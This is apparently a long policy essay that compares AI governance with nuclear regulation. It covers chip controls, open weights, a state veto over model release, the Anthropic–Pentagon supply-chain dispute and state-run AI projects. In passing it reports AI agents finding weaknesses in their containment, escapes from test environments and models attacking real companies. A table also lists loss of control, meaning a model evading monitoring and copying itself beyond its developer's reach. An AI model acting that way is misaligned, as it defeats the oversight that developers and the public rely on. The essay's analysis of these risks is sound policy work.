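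Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, counts avoiding worst-case thinking among the lessons for anyone who wants to verify limits on AI. Arms-control negotiators generally tried to make sure they would catch any violation large enough to matter, early enough to respond. By that standard, inspectors could tolerate a missing server but not a missing shipload. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, which suggests that present controls may fail to catch even large violations.

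The falling need for computation is a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the requirement would halve six times, and a model that took 29,000 chips would take about 450, which fit in one large room. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen much less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and decades of refinement have reduced the requirement only to around 4 kg.

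Controls on chips can therefore show who is working at the frontier, but they can't keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach for long. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Writing in 2024, he assumed that progress would keep coming mainly from more computing power. The gains from reinforcement learning and McCandlish's figures for the 2026 Claude models have since weakened that assumption. Chips still matter because developers also need enormous numbers of them for experiments and for serving customers, but inspectors can infer less from the size of a single training run.

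Horowitz and Kahn add that the current suppliers' dominance is temporary, because China has a strong incentive to build its own industry. That dominance may well end eventually, but a regime that lasts ten years could still be worth having, especially if developers learn to make their models safe in that time.

### Models already in circulation

People disagree about how many developers there are to control. Belfield thinks governments could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that AI development spans tens of firms and countries, so officials should work on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to control it tightly. Both can be right, because only a few companies can train the most capable model of the day, but many more can train or adapt one that is slightly behind, and some of them publish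 the weights.

This limits every function in the table, because a regulator has nobody to inspect, license or order once the weights are on thousands of computers. Horowitz and Kahn expect that if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to hoard advanced chips, and controlling the chips will achieve less. Kimi K2.7 was a small example of this in June 2026, when it reproduced the exploit code that had caused problems for Fable 5.

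The remaining benefit of controlling release is time. If a published model catches up with the frontier after nine months, refusing a release or limiting it to trusted partners gains at most nine months. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe export controls as a window whose value depends on how a country uses it.

The window can be quite useful against hacking. Anthropic shared Mythos 5 with a limited group at first so that trusted organisations could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The window would help less against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes longer to develop, test and distribute than a software patch. Delay therefore helps least against the danger that most resembles a weapon of mass destruction, and that danger gives a government its strongest reason to examine weights before anyone publishes them.

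### Without a Hiroshima

Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a long Russian version of the September essay, sets out the essay's political objection. Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned fear of nuclear weapons into political action, and AI has had no comparable event. The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 alarmed Washington, but they were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage. According to the essay, incidents like these are unlikely to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight needs.

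Disagreement about the danger weakens standard-setting most, because legislators who doubt that a risk is real won't impose expensive limits to reduce it. It matters less for security, because someone who fears AI and someone who only wants to beat China can agree that Chinese spies should not get the model weights.

The shock of Hiroshima may also have done less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than people assume. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it "too simple" to say that the shock convinced world leaders to stop it. In 1946, the year after the bombing, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. A study in Hatz's review attributes the rejection to a belief that the plan would cement American dominance, and an AI treaty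 drafted in Washington could meet the same objection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 1970.

The Foreign Affairs essay is sceptical about the treaty's record. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. But according to Minval Politika, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb anyway. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. The essay concludes that the nuclear order is at most an inspiration and certainly not a template.

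That is a fair judgement on the weapons treaties, but it has little bearing on reactors. Congress set up reactor licensing before the country had any commercial nuclear plants, and the AEC kept licensing reactors through years of argument about how dangerous they were.

The same confusion appears in older criticism. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) concentrates on the IAEA, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civilian plants to make sure that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material to military use. The IAEA does not license reactors; in the United States, the NRC does. The good arguments against an IAEA for AI, such as the difficulty of tracking software across borders, mostly don't apply to an American agency that licenses American developers.

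### What the comparison is good for

Hatz's review explains why scholars keep returning to the nuclear case even though so much of it fails to carry over to AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then checked their reference lists for further works. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She excluded those that did not engage enough with an actual nuclear case or theory, or made no recommendations for AI.

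The 43 that remained differ a good deal in how much they would borrow. Those on the early nuclear years mostly offer warnings, such as the failure of secrecy. Those on international strategy borrow concepts. One group of researchers, for instance, adapted arms race models and found that safety spending can raise overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Writers on international institutions discuss the IAEA constantly but mostly advise against copying it directly. Hatz finds the most optimism in the newest category, domestic safety regulation, where writers think AI rules can build on proven methods from nuclear power, aviation and other industries.

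Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. It supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry and shows which policies are unlikely to work for AI and why. It also makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once made similar ones about nuclear technology.

This is a good answer to critics who think a list of differences settles the matter. But her selection rules bias the result, because somebody who considers the comparison worthless is unlikely to write a detailed study of a nuclear case to advise on AI. The 43 works therefore come largely from people who had already found it worth using. The review also can't show that the lessons are correct. As some of the scholars admit, there was only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with different policies. Making bold ideas respectable also helps bad ones as much as good ones. Calls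 for a new Manhattan Project benefit, as does Daalder's argument that companies should not own AI because they may not own nuclear weapons.

Gibbons's comparison is most useful where it shows how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Her essay for War on the Rocks discusses "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armed forces guard their warheads and let almost nobody near them, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Unlike a warhead, a model can also cause trouble by acting on its own. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided into teams and found a weakness in the system that was supposed to contain them. RAND's grades of human attacker cover only part of the problem if the model itself may be trying to get past the security.

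Gibbons finds another difference in who makes the decision. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Yet voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse unlawful orders. The head of an AI company who decides to release a dangerous model answers to investors. Gibbons wants institutional guardrails on that decision and regulation that binds every company. Her argument would apply to anything that lets one unelected person put millions at risk, so it doesn't depend on AI being much like a bomb. But a guardrail could be an agency, a court or an independent board, and the comparison with the president doesn't show which of them should make the final decision.

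## The arguments for and against final state control

Final state control gives a different result from the standards-and-monitoring approach only when an examiner finds a model too dangerous and the developer wants to release it anyway. Only final control would then make the developer wait. Such cases would probably be rare, but one wrong release could matter more than all the routine ones together.

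### Harm that nobody can repay

Governments let firms take most risks because firms can pay for the damage afterwards. But Daalder thinks some risks are too catastrophic and irreversible for market competition to govern. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, for example, its developer could not compensate the people who died. He compares AI with medicines, which companies may not sell before years of trials, even if they fear losing to a rival.

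A rough calculation shows when this argument is strong. Suppose a month of extra testing has a probability *r* of catching a catastrophic fault, the delay costs *C*, and the catastrophe would cost *L*. The month is worth waiting for if the probability of such a fault is greater than *C*/(*rL*). In these made-up figures, *r* is one half, and the cost of delay to society includes everything customers would have gained from the model:

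| Who decides | Cost of a month's delay | Loss in a catastrophe | Should wait if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer worth $1 trillion | $2 billion | $1 trillion, all it has | 1 in 250 |
| Society, facing a $10 trillion catastrophe | $10 billion | $10 trillion | 1 in 500 |
| Society, facing a $100 trillion catastrophe | $10 billion | $100 trillion | 1 in 5,000 |

A developer ignores most of the harm it might do to other people, but also most of the good. In the middle row these two errors largely cancel out, but in the last row the developer would accept a risk twenty times higher than society should. The argument therefore justifies overruling firms about the largest dangers, but not a state veto over a model that gives bad legal advice.

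Delay can also do irreversible harm. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, lists faster drug discovery and better cancer diagnosis among the benefits people would have to give up, and somebody who dies waiting for a medicine can't be compensated either. This is a serious objection to a long ban but a weak one to a short review. According to Amodei, a new drug typically spends seven to eight years getting through regulators. A 30-day wait for the model that helped find it would add about 1 per cent to that time.

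### A race that nobody can leave alone

Even a developer that wants to wait may be afraid to. Daalder describes a race in which every firm believes that if it stops, someone less careful will get ahead. Firms do sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but its decision did not oblige the next developer with an equally capable model to do the same.

The number of firms matters too. Suppose five developers each build a model that is in fact too dangerous to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its own model safe. The chance that at least one of the models gets out is:

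1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If an agency also checks every model, and makes the same kind of mistake equally often but independently, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. But a second check also stops more safe models. If the developer and the agency each wrongly stop one safe model in ten, together they stop 19 in 100. An agency that only reads the developer's test results will also tend to repeat the developer's mistakes, so final control is worth much more if the agency can run its own tests.

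Daalder himself gives a good reply to this argument for state control. He thinks governments are caught in the same race, because they expect Beijing to go ahead with whatever Washington restrains. An agency under that pressure might approve exactly what a worried firm would have released. Koonin calls regulation that slows Western developers but not others "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

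A national rule would at least solve the domestic part of the problem, since OpenAI could delay a release without losing customers to Anthropic. Whether that is enough depends on how far behind foreign developers are. If they are several months behind, a month's review would preserve the lead, but a year's ban would give them time to catch up.

### Who has the right to decide

A dangerous model could harm many people who will never use it and have no say in what its developer does. Supporters of final state control conclude that a public body should decide. Amodei partly agrees, although he runs one of the firms that would lose power. He doubts that anyone can safely entrust the coming systems entirely to companies or entirely to governments, and he wants checks on both.

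But the public can decide through legislation, without an official approving each release. Legislatures set speed limits without approving every journey. Congress could similarly forbid the release of models that fail a set test and let the courts punish firms that break the rule. Public authority justifies a veto only if punishment would come too late, so this argument depends on the one about irreversible harm.

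Daalder argues that the state should control and own AI because no company may own a nuclear weapon, and the people who build AI think it may be about as dangerous. Besides Amodei, he cites Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, and then announced that he was leaving his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Tsimerman had earlier co-written a taxonomy of the ways AI might kill most or all of humanity.

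These people's fears are evidence of how large the danger is, but not of who should decide. Daalder also makes Amodei's view sound more definite than it is, since Amodei applies the nuclear comparison only to systems that may come later. Unlike AI, nuclear bombs have no ordinary customers, so nobody loses a useful tool when the state bans private ownership of them.

Even if the comparison held, it would justify state ownership, which goes further than final control over release. Daalder's comparison with medicines fits final control much better, because drug companies remain private.

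### What an official can know

Amodei wants the government to have a veto, but he acknowledges one of the main objections, which is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He associates this point with the economist Friedrich Hayek. A government tester may have 30 days with a model that its developer has watched through months of training and internal use. Amodei also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't easily foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

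Koonin, a physicist who was under secretary for science at the Department of Energy, doubts that making safety tests a condition of release would work, because the risks are too broad, people can use a model in too many ways, and the technology changes too fast. He would instead require developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show these records in confidence to a government body. He also sees merit in letting that body require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis.

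The power to require a fix is hard to tell apart from final control. If the body can't stop a developer from releasing the model without the fix, the requirement is only advice.

Ignorance is also a problem for the milder arrangement, because officials who can't recognise a dangerous model will struggle to write sensible standards or tell whether a firm has met them. One solution is to put the burden of proof on whoever knows more. Drug companies, for example, run and pay for the trials of their own products, and the agency examines the results. An agency that remains unsure can ask for more evidence, so its ignorance leads to delay more often than to a bad guess. But delay has drawbacks too, and a cautious agency could keep asking for more indefinitely.

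Dean Ball raises a different objection in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are so varied that a single licensing body could hardly manage them all. He also expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on such a body. He prefers national transparency rules for the worst risks, specialised testing by CAISI, and private organisations such as METR that check whether developers' safeguards work as claimed.

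Giving the agency less to judge is a fairly good answer to the difficulty of scope. Amodei would limit the blocking power to his four risks, which include cyberattacks and biological weapons. The agency would need experts in those subjects, but it wouldn't have to assess a model's other abilities, such as accounting.

Ball's worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. His private verifiers would spread knowledge, but if one reported that a safeguard didn't work, the developer's management would still decide whether to release the model, so power would remain concentrated there. Giving that power to an official is an improvement only if officials use it better, and Ball has reason to doubt that they would. He joined a legal brief on Anthropic's side of its dispute with the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department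 of War* (2026).

### Choosing winners

Adam Thierer makes the economic case against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees markets as a process of discovery, in which firms try many products and business models and nobody knows in advance which will succeed. He argues that under central control, officials would decide which firms to support and which technical solutions anyone develops.

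Thierer mostly attacks state ownership and government shares in AI companies, and his argument is strongest there. It applies less to an agency with a narrow veto over release, which doesn't choose what anyone builds. He also names generally applicable regulations among the better ways to deal with concerns about AI, and a rule against any developer releasing a model that fails a biological weapons test could be such a regulation.

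Part of his argument does apply to a veto. Customers can't discover uses for a model they can't access, and large firms can more easily wait a month and hire a team of lawyers than small ones can. Revenue and spending thresholds reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them, but they can't do much about the undiscovered uses, whose value nobody can measure.

### Did licensing cripple nuclear power?

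Opponents of licensing often cite American reactors as a warning. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that increasing regulation made plants more burdensome to build.

The cost of building American nuclear plants rose as more were built. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) collected the "overnight" costs (construction costs excluding interest) of 107 American plants. They then estimated the learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall each time total capacity doubles. Cost estimators had assumed rates of about 1 to 10 per cent, but the study found a rate of −115 per cent, which means that each doubling multiplied costs by 2.15. Grouping the plants by design made little difference to this result. In three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

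To find out why, they took one design, a large Westinghouse reactor, and divided its cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the engineers' office work. Each account's share of the total increase is its own increase divided by the increase for the whole plant:

share of account *i* = (*c*ᵢ,₂ − *c*ᵢ,₁) ÷ (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Here *c*ᵢ is the cost of the account, *C* is the cost of the plant, and 1 and 2 stand for 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, including engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72 per cent of the increase.

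That 72 per cent describes the kind of work that cost more, so it can't be read as the share due to regulation. The *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) comes closer to identifying a cause. It cites reports from the same government cost database that attribute most of the increase to "accountability type requirements". These include regulatory reviews and inspections, but also project control and testing, some of which any careful builder would do without a regulator.

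The database's final report, from 1988, describes how the costs multiplied. New safety rules kept appearing, designers changed their plans to meet them, and crews had to redo finished work. Managers became preoccupied with inspections, and morale fell. Regulation was clearly a major cause, though nobody can neatly separate its effects from those of the industry's poor response to it. Builders often started construction before enough of the engineering was done.

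Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building over a longer period, from 1976 to 2017. Its cost more than doubled, and safety rules explain only part of the increase. Workers at recent plants were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected.

Other countries license reactors too. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that South Korea's costs fell by about 40 per cent from its first reactor to its latest. China's fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1987 with imported French technology to about $1,300 for its newest design. Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified figures from these countries are mostly missing. If the figures are roughly right, licensing need not make reactors ever more expensive. Heikkilä (2025), in *Regulaatioerojen vaikutukset ydinvoimaloiden rakennuskustannuksiin ja -aikatauluihin*,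 a thesis written with MIT, finds that regulatory differences matter and that building several similar units reduces cost and construction time.

These studies omit important factors on both sides. Overnight costs exclude interest, so they understate the damage from delay. At 10 per cent interest, a half-built plant that has already cost $5 billion will have cost about $8 billion after five years of waiting. On the other side, the studies measure what the rules cost but not how many accidents they prevented. Orders for new reactors also collapsed partly because electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

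The lesson for AI is therefore limited, because much of the trouble came from rules that changed during construction, whereas a decision on release comes after the developer has built the model. Congress could avoid the worst of that trouble by fixing the tests for each model before its training begins and applying new tests only to later models. But a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, so officials would need an exception for emergencies, and developers would have good reason to worry about how often officials used it.

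### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Fears that officials would abuse a veto grew stronger in 2026, when Anthropic refused demands from the Defense Department and officials responded by using a broad security power. The case is only indirect evidence, because the department was a customer and wasn't ruling on a release.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not address the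 surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

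Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives a fair version of the department's argument that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander can't plan around a tool that might refuse an order. The department also told the court that it could not trust Anthropic after the company's public criticism. Government lawyers cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

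Anthropic replied that the department was punishing it for its views. It had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic also could not see or change the government version of Claude after deployment, and that the government eventually dropped its claim that the company could.

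Hegseth had used two different statutes, so two courts considered the case, and they reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the statute | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No; training Claude to refuse tasks is enough |
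| Did officials punish speech? | Yes | No, they acted over a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, because the government needed to act quickly |
| Result | Designation void, permanent injunction | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. Soon after the ban, his department was still negotiating with the company and telling it that the two sides were "very close".

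The D.C. Circuit majority noted that the department had done business with Anthropic for years while the company campaigned for AI safety, which suggests that the company's speech was not the problem. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority's reading of the statute is so broad that it could cover a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful conditions officials disliked.

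On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the restrictions on defence work remain in force.

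Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing. Concern about a tool that refuses orders can explain why the department would stop using Claude, but it doesn't easily explain a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Even on the majority's account, officials used a national security label to deal with a supplier that wouldn't accept their terms. This is good evidence for the fear that officials would use a release veto against companies in other disputes.

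However, the government did all this without a licensing law. It used procurement statutes in the spring and export controls in June, so refusing to create a release veto would not have protected Anthropic. A narrow law might offer more protection than the current improvised powers, but only if it were the only way to block a model on safety grounds. If Congress passed it while keeping those powers, officials could still use whichever had the fewest conditions.

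In this dispute, the firm wanted to keep restrictions on its model and the state wanted to remove them. This is also a problem for supporters of state control, who tend to assume that the state will be more cautious than the firm. A law on release should therefore let officials block or withdraw a model, but not force a developer to release one or remove its safeguards.

### Writing a veto that is hard to abuse

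Narrow grounds for blocking a release are the most important protection. In the two rulings, on much the same facts, Anthropic won under a statute that refers to adversaries and lost under one that refers to any person. A release law could list the dangers that justify blocking a model and require the agency to show that the model adds substantially to what people can already do with other available models. If Anthropic's tests were right, Lutnick might have struggled to show that about Fable 5.

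The law would also have to exclude vague suspicion as a reason to block a model. At the May hearing in Washington, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could together justify treating the models as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Yet the department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability is enough, officials can block any model they choose.

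Time limits would stop a temporary order from becoming permanent by neglect. An order might lapse after 30 days, for example, unless a judge extended it. Ordinary courts are much too slow for this. The California court gave its final ruling six months after Hegseth's announcement, and the Washington court took a month longer, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and would always end before a court could rule. Congress could guarantee developers a ruling in such cases, so that officials couldn't avoid one by lifting an order early.

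Publishing reasons makes it harder for officials to decide first and find a justification later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials accused the Pentagon of justifying its decision after making it. They say an agency must identify a specific threat, assess the consequences, consider alternatives and write down its reasoning before it acts. Hegseth issued his formal determination four days after announcing the result.

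An agency can't publish instructions for getting a model to produce a cyber weapon, but it could disclose the type of danger, the test the model failed and how other models did on the same test. The judge and the developer's lawyers would see the rest.

Judicial review is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because judges are reluctant to overrule officials on national security. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during a war. Any developer that challenges a release order will face the same comparison. For review to offer much protection, the law would have to specify how strong the government's evidence must be and put the burden of proof on the government after the first few weeks.

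As a further protection, Amodei suggests that anyone facing regulatory or legal action from the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A frontier developer already has such access, but a small company whose product depends on the blocked model might not.

These safeguards could let a dangerous model through. An agency that strongly suspected a model was dangerous but had little proof would lose in court, and the harm might be irreversible. A reasonable compromise is to let the agency block a model immediately for a few weeks on modest evidence, but require much better evidence for a longer block. If the agency is wrong, a few weeks' delay does the developer little harm. The agency should also not be a major buyer of the models, as the Defense Department is, because a customer has its own reasons to pressure a supplier.

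### Aviation rules now, nuclear rules later

Amodei thinks the right amount of state power depends on how dangerous the models are. In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws, because nobody yet knew which dangers would appear or how to test for them. He now wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and can ground them. He thinks more aggressive measures may be necessary if the most powerful systems come to look like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and so threaten humanity as a whole.

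He doesn't say what those measures would be. Since he already accepts a veto over release, they would presumably apply earlier, to training and internal deployment. His November outline for a federal law would already block some training runs.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows a well-known weakness of the aviation model. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane, and Boeing didn't fully explain a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA used its final control to ground the plane for 20 months, but only after both crashes. Waiting for disasters is already a terrible way to learn about an aircraft's faults, and it would be unacceptable for an AI model that could kill millions.

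So it matters what evidence would show that models had reached the nuclear stage, and whether anyone would see it in time. Amodei gives only one hint. Severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse. Some plausible signs for his four risks are:

| Danger | Evidence of a nuclear-level threat | Would it come in time? |
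|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Beginners with the model complete the hard steps of making a harmless stand-in for a pathogen far more often than beginners with only the internet | Probably, if developers run the trial before release, but it could take months |
| Cyberattacks | The model finds and exploits flaws in vital systems faster than their owners can repair them | Probably, while the model stays on its developer's servers |
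| Loss of control | The model evades monitoring and keeps copies of itself running where its developer can't stop them | Perhaps not, because the first clear evidence might be an escape |
| Automated research | Models design much better successors with little human help | Only if the developer tells someone |

Mythos Preview is an encouraging example because Anthropic found its hacking ability before general release. The agent break-ins of July are discouraging because, according to Daalder, Anthropic did not discover that its models had attacked real companies until it checked its logs after OpenAI's disclosure. Developers may learn what a model can do before release but not find out until afterwards what it will do when nobody expects trouble.

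Congress is even slower. Amodei says it can take several years to act, and he thinks systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" are likely if current trends continue for another year or two. If both estimates are right, a government that waits for the signs in the table before drafting a law will be too late. Amodei wants to lay the foundations now for a faster response, but he also warns against going further than the evidence supports, as he thinks early AI laws risked doing.

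Congress could reconcile these aims by passing the stronger rules in advance and having them take effect only if an independent panel finds one of the listed signs. A president with a grudge would be tempted to abuse this emergency power, so it would need the same limits as a release veto. The law would also need to require developers to give the panel the relevant test results within days, since most of the early evidence will be on their computers.

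## Direct state development

If the state can only veto release, a dangerous model stays with the private firm that built it. The United States avoided this problem with the atomic bomb because the government funded it, owned it and kept it. Some people want the state to do the same with frontier AI. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in early 2026 that it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence (AGI), though he thought it unlikely to happen.

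### Weights, staff and money

State development can take several forms, depending on who owns the weights, who employs the researchers and who pays:

| Form | Who owns the weights | Who employs the staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single government project | State | State, contractors or both | Taxpayers |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | State | Contractor | Taxpayers, who also pay the contractor a fee |
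| Partnership with allies and companies | Open to negotiation, with the US government deciding on access | Mostly the companies | Governments, companies and investors |
| Purchase of existing firms | State, through the firms | The firms or the civil service | Taxpayers, who first have to pay the shareholders |
| Seizure of existing firms | State | The firms or the civil service | Shareholders at first, then taxpayers if a court awards compensation |

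The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a government project, but contractors did most of the work. The army ran the project under General Leslie Groves, choosing the sites, enforcing secrecy, paying the costs, and owning the factories and everything they made. Companies designed, built and operated the factories with their own employees. DuPont made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, because it didn't want to look like a war profiteer. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. Even the civilian scientists who designed the bomb at Los Alamos worked for the University of California. Groves had wanted to make them army officers, but several leading physicists objected.

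This arrangement outlasted the war. The Department of Energy owns the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, while contractors run them and employ nearly all the staff. Contractors can pay more than the civil service, where most salaries are capped at about $200,000 a year. The department can also change the contractor without moving the laboratory. In 2003, after a series of security and management failures, it decided to make the University of California compete for the Los Alamos contract, which the university had held for 60 years. A consortium that included the university won.

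In an AI laboratory of this kind, the government would own the computers and weights, and a company such as OpenAI might supply the researchers for a fee. If OpenAI did badly, the government could keep the model and give the work to Anthropic. But AI researchers get much of their pay in company shares, which would be worth less if the company didn't own its best model, so a contractor might struggle to keep its researchers.

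### What the bomb cost

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. More than 80 per cent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford and only about 4 per cent to Los Alamos. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were planning to spend about $650 billion between them that year, mostly on AI data centres and the chips inside them. At that rate, they would spend the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in less than three weeks:

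$35 billion ÷ ($650 billion ÷ 365 days) ≈ 20 days

This exaggerates the difference, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s. The project's $2 billion was about 0.9 per cent of the country's output in 1945, and the same share today would be roughly $280 billion. The four companies would still spend that in a little over five months.

A state project wouldn't need to match all of this, since the companies also use their data centres to serve customers. But in the 2024 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run might need a 5-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars. Only a government could pay for the atomic bomb in 1942, but private investors already fund frontier AI, so a state project would have to replace their money or persuade them to keep investing.

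### A project shared with allies

Belfield would spread the cost through a partnership of the United States, allied democracies and leading companies. The US government would provide security and quickly arrange land, permits and electricity. Allies would contribute money and what the United States lacks, such as Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch machines inside them. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with suppliers from several countries. Each partner country's level of access depended on how much it paid. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

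The partnership would start by ordering the next generation of chips in advance, building one data centre and training one model. If that went well, it would build a larger data centre and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects, with chipmakers selling to it first and perhaps eventually only to it. People in member countries could use the model through central servers. Alternatively, the partnership could send the model's weights to licensed firms in each country, much as an enrichment plant sends fuel to power stations. Unlike fuel, the weights would not be used up, so each firm would keep a complete copy of the model that could be stolen.

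Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a hostile race. A national project ranks first only for security, and private projects only for feasibility, because they already exist. The rankings are his judgement, and they depend on allies having real influence. Yet he expects the US government to make the decisions and only notify or consult its allies, whose main protection would be the threat to leave.

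Britain's experience in the 1940s shows that a promise to an ally may be worth little. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed in Quebec to pool their atomic work and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Three years later, senators who did not know about the agreement wrote the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from American atomic work.

### Buying the firms or taking them

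Buying the existing developers would be expensive. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5 per cent of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI is worth about $800 billion. At that price, all six would cost $16 trillion, half of what the American economy produces in a year. The government could instead buy just OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI alone is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and Google would keep building frontier models privately.

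Seizing an AI company without a law from Congress would probably fail in court. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them within two months. Congress has more freedom to authorize a takeover. The government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920, and under a law Congress passed in 1918, it paid their owners rent based on past earnings. An AI company would be harder to keep running than a railway, which can operate with replacement staff. Researchers who resent a takeover can resign, and the model weights they leave behind may be out of date within months.

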